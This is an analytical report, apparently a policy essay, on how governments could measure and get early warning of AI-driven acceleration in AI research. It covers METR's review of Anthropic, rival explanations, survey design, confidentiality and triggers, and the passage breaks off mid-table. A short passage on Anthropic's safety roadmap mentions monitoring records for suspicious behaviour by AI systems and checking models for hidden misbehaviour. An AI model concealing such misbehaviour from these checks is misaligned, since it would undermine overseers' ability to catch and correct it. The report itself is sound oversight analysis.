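A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. Progress across the industry had already sped up once, when developers began to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI dates that acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90%. The post argues that this acceleration happened at OpenAI and that Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Agents were too weak to have caused the first acceleration, so perhaps they didn't cause the second. Anthropic may just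 have adopted the same technique later.

OpenAI had already accelerated near the start of METR's earlier period, so including its models makes the earlier slope steeper and the change smaller. This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

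The catch-up explanation fits late 2025 well, and METR also suspects causes other than AI for that period. It fits what METR learned about 2026 from internal data less well, though outsiders have to take this largely on trust. Even METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The production function offers a partial check. Under Redwood Research's formula, AI alone would make Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast only if uplift were about 3.8. Given the ratings in the first table, uplift can be that high only if level 3 work has become about four times as fast and level 4 work takes almost no time. Kwa's central estimate of uplift, 2.5, would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Either researchers gain more from AI than their code output suggests, or labour contributes more to progress than the formula assumes, or AI's share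 of the acceleration is closer to half than to 80%. The last explanation seems at least as likely as the others.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

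Amdahl's law shows how both facts can be true. Suppose every code change used to take the same time and coding was half of all research work. If AI makes 12% of the changes by itself and people make the other 88% one and a half times as fast as before, research labour becomes about 1.26 times as effective. Progress is then 12% faster under the square root formula. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so no capability index is precise enough to detect a change of that size reliably. A finding of no significant speed-up therefore doesn't rule out a small one.

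Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab may have changed a great deal in a few weeks, since agents improve quickly, or he may have meant that AI does a lot of useful work on each new Gemini model, which would be true even if the index kept rising at the same rate. Faster releases are not evidence of acceleration either, because a company can release twice as many models that each improve half as much.

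The October report is the better evidence because it compares a measured trend with the same trend in earlier periods. But it still comes from the company, and nobody has examined Google DeepMind's records as METR examined Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure how badly it predicts with a number called the loss. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

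*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

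The ratio is so large partly because the old slope was so small. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. In this account, a model called Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of delayed research, and OpenAI could then quickly use compute it could not use before. People could have done all of that research without AI. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but says that anyone who credits AI with the steeper slope should first rule it out.

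Anthropic's data give this some support. On 4 December, its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their slopes are not directly comparable. But if OpenAI's loss had already been falling by 0.05 a year, its recent slope would have been only 3 times as steep as the earlier one, and far fewer people would have noticed the change.

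The other puzzle is that broader measures do not show the change. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break in early 2026, though both should have risen sharply if models had begun to improve seven times as fast in every respect. METR used its index for its tests of public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

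After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write working programs. Kaplan explains that the loss does not depend on this second stage. When developers scaled up reinforcement learning, ECI scores rose a lot and the loss barely changed. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer, for example to reason through a problem step by step. A model can get better at this without getting better at predicting text, and vice versa. Benchmarks reward both abilities, and the balance between them has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, but it would explain why the reasoning models of 2024 improved benchmark scores but not the loss, while the models of 2026 improved the loss much more than benchmark scores.

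### Reconciling the results

The pace of one developer's index doubled, the pace of another's didn't change, and a third developer's loss began to fall seven times as fast. Much of the disagreement could arise because each figure compares a developer with its own past. Suppose one developer's models used to improve by 10 points a year and now improve by 20, while another's have always improved by 20 a year. The first would report a doubling and the second no acceleration, although both now move at the same speed and may use AI to the same extent. A developer that was late to reasoning models, or had trouble with pretraining, will look as if it has accelerated once it catches up.

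The companies may also really differ in how much research they have automated. Anthropic's agents led 26% of its research work by August, while people were still involved in most code changes at Google DeepMind. These are different measures, so they don't prove that Anthropic has automated more, but greater automation would be the natural explanation if Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be larger.

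The companies might also differ in how much compute limits them, because research that needs enormous experiments gains less from extra labour than research that a team can test on a few chips. Davidson argues that METR's result counts against the most extreme view of this bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The result does not test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

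Economists' standard method for this kind of problem is growth accounting. They measure how much each input grew, calculate how much of the growth in output those inputs explain, and attribute the remainder to everything else. Suppose a developer's rate of progress doubles while its research staff grows by half and its compute for experiments doubles. Under the square root formula, the extra staff and compute alone would make progress 1.73 times as fast (√(1.5 × 2)), and an uplift of 1.33 from AI would explain the rest. If neither staff nor compute had grown, the same doubling would have required an uplift of 4.

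The calculation needs one correction that is hard to make. Developers have added staff and compute for years, often without visibly speeding up progress, probably because improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Some of the extra staff and chips only maintain the existing pace, so the true uplift in the example would be higher than 1.33. To estimate how much higher, a statistical office would need several years of figures from the same developer on staff, compute for experiments and compute for training. R&D surveys already collect staff figures, and they could collect the other two with some changes to the form.

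## Collecting the figures: legal powers, cost and confidentiality

Developers currently decide which figures to publish. A statistical office could require the same figures from all of them every year, but its legal powers come with restrictions that suit an industry with thousands of companies better than one with five or six.

### Compulsory answers and the ban on regulatory use

The law that governs the census also requires American companies to answer the business R&D survey. It sets a fine of $500 for refusing and $10,000 for a deliberately false answer, although a general law on criminal fines allows somewhat more. These sums are too small to matter much to an AI developer. The survey depends less on fines than on large companies' habit of responding and the persistence of Census staff. Even so, 29% of the companies in the 2023 round didn't respond.

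In return, the Census Bureau may use the answers only for statistics. It can't give them to a regulator, the tax authority or a court, and an employee who leaks one can go to prison for up to five years.

In 1962 Congress extended this protection to the copies of census returns that companies keep. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had been unable to get the returns of a paper company, St. Regis, from the Bureau, so it demanded the company's own copies. The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC in 1961. The protection doesn't cover the payroll records and computer logs from which a company compiles its answers.

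The distinction matters to AI developers. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in October. A company in that position would be more open with an office that cannot pass its answers to investigators.

Britain has a similar arrangement. Under a 1947 law, a business that doesn't return a compulsory survey risks a fine of up to £2,500, and under a 2007 law, an official who unlawfully discloses an answer risks up to two years in prison.

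The ban on regulatory use is a serious drawback when the figures cover AI research. If one developer's answers showed that agents had taken over nearly all of its research, the statisticians could include those answers in a total but couldn't warn a safety agency about the company. An agency with the power to act would need a separate law to collect the figures, and companies would probably answer that agency more cautiously.

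### How many hours the answers would take

American agencies must estimate how long a form takes to answer and get approval from the White House budget office before sending it to ten or more respondents. This rule would probably cover a survey of only five developers, because officials presume that a survey sent to most of an industry reaches at least ten respondents. In past rounds, the Census Bureau estimated that the long form of the business R&D survey took about 15 hours to answer and the short form a little over half an hour. British statisticians also use wage rates to convert respondents' time into money.

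No agency has published such an estimate for figures on automated AI research. The hours below are rough guesses for a developer with several thousand staff, based on which records it probably has:

| Figure | Existing records | What the company would have to add | First report (hours) | Later reports (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff in full-time equivalents | Payroll | A list of teams that do AI R&D | 20 | 10 |
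| Compute spending | Cloud bills and purchase records | A rule for chips that also serve customers | 40 | 20 |
| Spending on agents | Access logs for each staff account | A way to separate research from product work, and a price | 200 | 40 |
| Compute by purpose | Logs of jobs run on each cluster | A label for the purpose of every job | 1,000 | 100 |
| Survey of 500 staff | None | A questionnaire that takes ten minutes | 125 | 100 |
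| Task ratings | Messages, documents and agent logs | A task list, a rating method and human checks | 1,500 | 300 |
| **Total** | | | **2,885** | **570** |

Classifying compute by purpose takes a lot of work because a cluster's logs record who started a job and how many chips it used, but not why it was run. Adding a compulsory label to every job might take two engineers three months, or nearly 1,000 hours in total. They would also have to deal with inaccurate labels, since some colleagues would always choose the first one on the list. Chan and colleagues consider this breakdown relatively straightforward to track. That is plausible for a rough split, but separating agents from the experiments they start would take considerably more work.

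Task ratings cost even more. Anthropic has shown that a model can do most of the rating, but people would still need to check the results. If two staff members each spent 20 minutes per task on 300 tasks, the checks alone would take 200 staff hours.

A statistical office might not need to ask companies for staff numbers. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the Census Bureau can already link its business surveys to records of each company's hires, departures and earnings. Payroll processors have similar data sooner, and one, ADP, covers more than 25 million American employees. These records don't show which engineers do research, so each company would still have to list its research teams.

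At $250 an hour, the whole set would cost about $720,000 in the first year and $140,000 in each later year. The $140,000 is what 60 OpenAI researchers at the November median would spend on agents in a day. Even if the guesses are too low by a factor of five, cost isn't a strong reason for a large developer to refuse. Cost could be a strong reason for a start-up with 40 employees, which should fill in only the first three rows, if any. Those rows take 70 hours a year once the system exists and are enough to calculate the agent spending share.

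### Publishing a total for three companies

Official statistics protect companies by adding them together, which works badly when only a few companies matter. Under a common test, the p-percent rule, statisticians subtract the two largest contributions from the total and compare the remainder with the largest. With a limit of 10%, the rule gives these results for two industries of three companies each:

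| Contributions | Remainder after the two largest | Remainder as a share of the largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 | 20 | 40% | Publish |
| 60, 35 and 5 | 5 | 8% | Withhold |

The rule is meant to stop the second-largest company from working out the largest company's figure. In the second industry, the company that contributed 35 can subtract its own figure from the published total of 100 and learn that the largest contributed at most 65, only 8% above the true 60. In the first industry, the same subtraction gives 70, which is 40% above the true 50. If an industry had only two companies, each could use this subtraction to calculate the other's figure exactly.

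The rule assumes that a company knows only its own contribution, but AI companies know much more. If the smallest company in the first industry published its 20, the second-largest could subtract that and its own 30 from the total and learn that the largest spent exactly 50. A developer that publishes its own figure can therefore expose a competitor's. Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with computing while developing models of their own, so each knows part of a rival's compute bill before any statistician publishes a total.

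An index number shows growth but not the underlying amounts. Suppose the first industry's contributions of 50, 30 and 20 become 150, 45 and 20 a year later. The office would publish a rise from 100 to 215. A competitor that correctly guessed its own starting share at 30% could still work out that the other two together had grown 2.4-fold, but not which of them had grown. This leak is modest and probably acceptable.

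Publishing ranges instead of exact figures reveals less about individual companies but also hides some changes. If an office published the agent spending share in steps of 25 percentage points, a rise from 26% to 49% would not show, while a rise from 49% to 51% would appear as a jump to the next range. A median protects confidentiality less than it seems to, because the median of three companies is one company's exact figure.

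The office could also ask companies for permission to publish, as some statistical agencies do when one business dominates a total. Anthropic and OpenAI might agree for figures they already release. But a company could refuse in a year when its figure was embarrassing, leaving a gap in the series for the year readers most wanted to see.

Another remedy is to let a few outsiders study the full answers. The United States has secure data centres where approved researchers can analyse confidential business records, under the same penalties for disclosure as Census staff. Officials check every result before releasing it. Researchers could examine whether spending on AI agents predicts faster progress, but they couldn't publish a finding about a named developer.

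### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic had almost the opposite terms, because the evaluators could publish a conclusion about one company but not most of the evidence for it. Besides the benchmark and compute data mentioned earlier, METR saw forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz. Brinsa adds that METR learned when each model became available to most employees. This date is useful because a model can help with research for months before its release, or without ever being released.

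Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and could not try them.

The company could redact any non-public information, and METR had no veto. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and to say whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusion.

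METR disagreed in part with Anthropic, even though Anthropic controlled the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, according to Bot Mutiny. No outsider has therefore confirmed Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work. A statistical office could legally require an answer, though it seldom inspects the records behind one.

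METR also depends on companies inviting it back, and its precautions, though careful, can't change that. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down a job offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),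 Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but considered them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

#### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White wrote that the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

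Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the material's sensitivity was a reason not to publish it, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. This is a good reply to Anthropic's argument. The company could still doubt whether a committee of politicians can keep a secret as well as a statistical office whose staff risk prison for leaks. The committee's formal power to call for papers is also hard to use against a company that keeps them abroad. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

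### CSET's options

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed other ways to get the information at a workshop in July 2025. Participants did not agree on firm recommendations, so Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, set out options instead:

- Developers could disclose key indicators, voluntarily or by law, to the government or to the public. A two-tier system would give officials the sensitive details and the public a more general account.
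- Officials could use softer methods, such as informal requests, invited testimony and partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works with developers.
- The government could compel private disclosure with existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, or create new ones.
- Stronger whistleblower protection could help employees report dangerous developments that break no law.

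In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting that depends on a presidential order can therefore end within 15 months, too soon to produce a useful statistical series.

Toner and colleagues also list seven kinds of evidence from inside companies. They rate researchers' impressions and measurements of research progress as especially feasible and especially valuable. They give neither rating to spending and employment patterns, which statistical offices know best how to collect.

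That ranking doesn't fit the situation in late 2026 very well. When the workshop met, most researchers probably spent too little on agents for the figures to be informative. Spending has since grown enormously at OpenAI, so it is now a far more informative measure. Researchers' impressions are easy to collect, but METR's experience with self-reports is a good reason to give them less weight. The workshop's preference for measuring progress directly still looks right, and a spending survey could not replace such measurement.

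### What existing laws require

Toner and colleagues concluded in January that the new transparency rules in California and the European Union (EU) did little to reveal how automated AI research had become. The main rules, including New York's, are:

| Rule | Main duties for large developers | Coverage of automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Covers dangers from models at work inside the company, without asking how much research they do |
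| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Requires no figures on the share of research done by AI |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Document training compute; companies that sign the code also assess and report severe risks | The code names the ability to automate AI research as a capability to consider, but sets no measure of its actual use |

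California's summaries of internal risk come closest to what a survey would need. A large developer normally sends one to the state's emergency office every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The state could ask companies to attach figures on staff and agent spending, but current law doesn't require any, so a developer could comply fully by explaining why it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

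SB 53 also has a useful rule on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR had to negotiate the right to disclose similar information about redactions.

The EU asks for a more concrete number, the compute used to train a model, but this total doesn't show whether people or AI designed the training. Its rules also focus on models that companies place on the European market. Most automated AI research takes place inside companies outside the EU, and Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover models used only inside such a company.

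### The case against mandatory reporting

The strongest objection concerns trade secrets. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions because the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If they did, the measure would speed up the progress it is meant to help governments cope with.

This argument is convincing for the material Anthropic removed from METR's report. An estimate of how much a new training method helps could tell a competitor which method to copy. The argument is much less convincing for the annual cost of research staff or agents, which shows that a company uses agents heavily but not how to use them well. OpenAI has voluntarily published its researchers' spending on agents. A breakdown of compute by purpose is a harder case, since it could reveal a bet on a new kind of training. An office could keep its categories broad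 and store the answers offline, but it would still hold several developers' secrets in one place, which would attract foreign spies.

Another objection is that companies would shape the figures to please whoever reads them, which they could do without lying. The invented developer with $800 million of agent spending and $500 million of staff costs has an agent spending share of 62%. If it moved product engineers who cost $300 million into its research department on paper, the share would fall to 50%.

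Anthropic's August risk report stated publicly that the speed-up was below two. This was consistent with the company's private estimate of just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But the wording could easily lead readers to infer too low a figure, and Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Confidentiality reduces the motive for such choices, because neither investors nor regulators see a company's answer to a statistical survey. It reduces the motive less if a few companies make up the whole total and each knows that its answer will move the headline figure. A statistical office should therefore ask for the previous year's figure under the new definitions whenever a company reorganises. It could also compare agent spending with access logs for a few randomly chosen weeks. Statistical offices rarely audit answers this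 closely, but doing so would be affordable with five or six companies.

Compulsion could also make companies less open. Some workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that developers had been willing to share information informally. Strict duties could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear, and the law might keep requiring indicators that had become outdated as agents changed the work. These are good reasons to keep the compulsory list short and to let the statistical office, rather than the legislature, write the questions. The case for having no list is weaker, because informal sharing depends on goodwill and a company has least reason to share a figure that would justify intervention.

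An American survey would not cover developers in other countries, such as DeepSeek. Toner and colleagues suggest that governments may want to use intelligence agencies to learn about companies outside their jurisdiction. R&D statistics use a less secretive method, in which each country surveys its own companies under shared definitions. China's statistics bureau already follows almost the same definition of R&D as the United States. If both countries added a question on agent spending, they could compare national totals without exchanging any company's answers, provided that each had enough developers to publish a total.

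## Using the figures as an early warning

A national total for agent spending would be useful to economists even if it came out two years late. A government that fears a rapid acceleration needs the figure much sooner and needs to know how it would respond.

A good warning indicator changes before the event and reaches officials while they can still act. It rarely raises false alarms, and companies find it hard to manipulate. Someone has decided in advance what will happen when it reaches a certain level. The event here is a lasting acceleration in AI progress due to automation, for example when a developer's models start to improve twice as fast because agents do much of the research.

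### Which indicators move first

An agent becomes able to do a research task, staff start to hand the task over, research speeds up, and months later the company has a better model. Toner and colleagues expect test scores to be leading indicators because AI systems have an ability before companies use it, and they class information on how companies use AI as a trailing indicator. But although the use of agents trails their ability, it still comes before the faster progress that a government wants to be warned about.

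Benchmark trends are the last figures to show that research has sped up. The research behind a set of models is already over by the time their scores show a faster trend (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Indicator | Moves early | Arrives quickly | Few false alarms | Hard to manipulate | Tied to an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | Yes, earliest of all | Yes | No, companies may not use the skills | Partly | Partly, in company policies |
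| Agent spending share | Yes | Yes | Partly, prices also move it | Partly | No |
| Task share | Yes | Yes, if a model does the rating | Partly, small rating errors matter | No, the company rates itself | No |
| Agents' success on assigned tasks | Yes | Yes | Partly, staff choose the tasks | Partly | No |
| Share of code written by AI | Yes, but already near its maximum | Yes | No, some code is padding | No | No |
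| Staff estimates of uplift | Yes | Yes | No, people misjudge it | No | No |
| Capital share | No | Yes | No, larger training runs raise it | Partly | No |
| Number of researchers | No, it may rise until late | Yes | No, it has many other causes | Mostly | No |
| Pace of improvement | No, it is the event itself | No, it takes several new models | Partly, one model can cause a jump | Partly | Yes, at Anthropic |

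Tests of research skills are becoming less useful just when governments need them. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). When a test saturates, a better model no longer gets a noticeably better score. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that AI's research abilities were getting harder to measure.

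False alarms add up when an office checks often. If it checked five developers every month, and each check had a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, it would raise 1.2 false alarms a year (60 × 0.02), and officials would soon stop reacting. If it waited for two alarming months in a row for the same developer, and errors in different months were unrelated, it would raise a false alarm about once every 40 years. But many errors persist from month to month. For example, if a company moves product engineers into its research department, its agent spending share will be too low in every later month.

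Comparing two different indicators protects against false alarms better than waiting another month. The agent spending share and the task share would make a good pair because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. A change in the price of agents affects only the spending share, while a lenient judge affects only the task share. If both rose sharply in the same quarter, a false alarm would be much less likely.

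### How late the figures arrive

The US business R&D survey is far too slow to give a warning. The tables for 2023 appeared in September 2025, about 21 months after the year ended. With the same delay, figures for 2026 would appear around September 2028.

Anthropic's automation index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% seven months before the survey's tables for 2026 came out. The February figure is doubtful, and if it should have been 10%, the index would reach 100% about three months after the tables came out. The tables would also give only an average for 2026, about 20% on the steeper line, which would not show how fast the share was rising.

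A survey of five or six developers could be much faster because statisticians would not have to draw a sample, follow up with thousands of companies or estimate answers for those that did not respond. They could also phone a developer about a strange number on the day it arrived. The table shows what an office could have published at the end of August 2026 if it took two months to process a quarterly survey and one month to process a monthly one. It assumes the share was 1% in February.

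| Latest figure at the end of August | If the share rose by equal points each month | If it rose by an equal percentage each month |
|---|---|---|
| Annual survey | None for 2026 | None for 2026 |
| Quarterly survey (April to June) | 14% | 6% |
| Monthly survey (July) | 22% | 15% |
| **True share in August** | **26%** | **26%** |

A quarterly survey would be good enough for steady growth. But if growth sped up, the office could report 6% when the true share was already 26%, so a monthly survey would be worth the extra work.

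The Census Bureau already works at this speed. Its fortnightly survey of AI use grew out of a weekly survey it set up in spring 2020 to track how small businesses were coping with the pandemic. A survey this frequent has to be short. It could ask for staff costs and spending on agents, since developers could take both from existing records. Task ratings would take more work, but a model could rate the tasks every month while people checked a sample once a quarter.

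Monthly figures would also be erratic, because researchers may run far more agents in the weeks before a release than over the Christmas holidays. A three-month average would smooth this out but would bring back some of the delay. The office should set up the survey well before anyone needs it, because getting the approval that American agencies need for a new form could use up much of the warning time.

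### Choosing a trigger

Neither the developers that publish these figures nor the researchers who propose them have said what level should prompt action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* treats this as a central weakness of such metrics. A company can report that AI leads 26% of its research, but neither the company nor its critics can point to a number at which the company would have to slow down.

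Some AI researchers doubt that anyone can choose such a number well. The paper cites a survey of 25 researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. One participant objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. For example, a limit on the share of tasks that agents lead would be easy to check, but a company could stay below it while its agents made the few decisions that mattered most.

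A government could still set a sensible trigger by working backwards from the time it needs:

trigger = level to act before − monthly rise × (months of delay + months needed to act)

Suppose a government needs six months to prepare safeguards and wants them in place before agents lead half of a developer's research. Suppose also that the share led by agents rises by 4.2 percentage points a month, as Anthropic's did on average. In a monthly survey, a change can be up to two months old when the office publishes it, with one month until the period ends and one for processing. The government should therefore start preparing when the published share reaches about 16% (50 − 4.2 × 8, for six months of preparation and two of delay). In a quarterly survey, the change can be five months old, which lowers the trigger to about 4%. In the annual survey, it can be 33 months old, and no trigger would be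 low enough.

A trigger of 4% would be nearly useless because a few wrong ratings could set it off. Governments could limit the harm from false alarms by attaching modest actions to low triggers. At 16%, officials might ask outside evaluators to examine the company's records. They could reserve stricter measures, such as limits on using new models for research, for a higher level confirmed by a second indicator.

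*Comprehension Audits* proposes a different trigger, based on whether people still understand the research. An independent auditor would pick an important experiment or change to the code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's right to release anything. The closest published metric is OpenAI's figure for how often people intervene in agents' work, but people may intervene because the output looks wrong, without understanding the code.

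Unlike the spending and task figures, these audits specify an action to take. But they would warn of a loss of human understanding, not an acceleration in research. A team could pass every audit even if agents helped it work five times as fast. Careless work unrelated to AI could also cause a team to fail one.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has come closest to a real trigger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document on how it will handle dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated R&D. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also meet it if AI helped it make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. In April, Anthropic clarified the definition after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear.

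According to Zinner, the second route requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling due only to more staff or chips does not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.

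Whether the pace of progress counts as doubled could depend on the choice of baseline. On METR's estimates, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their old pace, and factors other than AI would alone have raised it to about 1.2 times. If Anthropic could have sustained that 1.2 times pace without AI, the current pace is about 1.6 times the baseline (1.9 ÷ 1.2), well short of a doubling. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the speed-up of 2025.

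#### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the coverage date as 15 July, so the information was a month old when it came out. Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". But it was less confident of this than in earlier reports, partly because of the saturated tests. It rated the risk from automated R&D as low.

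Anthropic had an unreleased model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best public one. It did not plan to release the model, but it also did not slow its development work in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the coverage date. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold but did not conclude that they had. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

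The difference between 2 and the 1.97 that METR calculated from the private report is far too small to measure, so a trigger of exactly 2 leaves the company without a clear course of action when its best estimate is close to 2. A better rule would include a probability. For example, Anthropic could commit to act once it saw at least a one-in-four chance that progress had doubled. Under that rule, it might have had to act in July even though most researchers thought the threshold had not been crossed.

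The estimate also changed quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR put it at 1.9. METR had already asked for more leading indicators in May, when it reviewed the February risk report.

#### Three filings in two weeks

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and American law requires such companies to tell investors about their risks. Zinner compared three versions of its filing:

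| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The day before the last filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, because the policy lets Anthropic count progress that it "observes or expects", and the filing is about the company's progress as a whole.

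Counting expected progress is sensible for an early warning, because if Anthropic had to wait until several finished models confirmed a doubling, the warning would come after the acceleration had begun. In the filing, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

However, outsiders can't check the expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen. A company could also put off a declaration by forecasting slower progress. A statistical office could help by collecting the forecasts in confidence and later publishing how accurate they were.

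#### What happens after the threshold

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explanation of the policy by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. It does not oblige the company to pause. Zinner's examples of the goals include recording all critical AI development activity and having AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, ambitious security research, and systematic checks for hidden misbehaviour in Anthropic's models.

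These steps are useful, particularly the records, since the company warns that it may stop understanding how some of its own research works. But many of them would have been worth taking in July too. Anthropic lists its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry separately and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. This is a reasonable worry for a single company, and a good reason for governments to tie the more demanding actions to a trigger that applies to every developer.

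### When experts read the same figures differently

An indicator could meet every test and still fail to persuade people. Toner and colleagues found that experts at their workshop fell roughly into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off. Each camp could explain away evidence for the other's view. If AI agents did badly with a mouse and keyboard, one expert might see a deep limitation and another might see poor software that would soon be fixed. If agents took over more research tasks, a sceptic could reply that these were the easy ones and progress would stop at the hard ones. Toner and colleagues concluded that data might not be enough to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

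They describe four ways in which automation could develop. The predictions in the table follow from their descriptions:

| How automation develops | Task share | Work left for people | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
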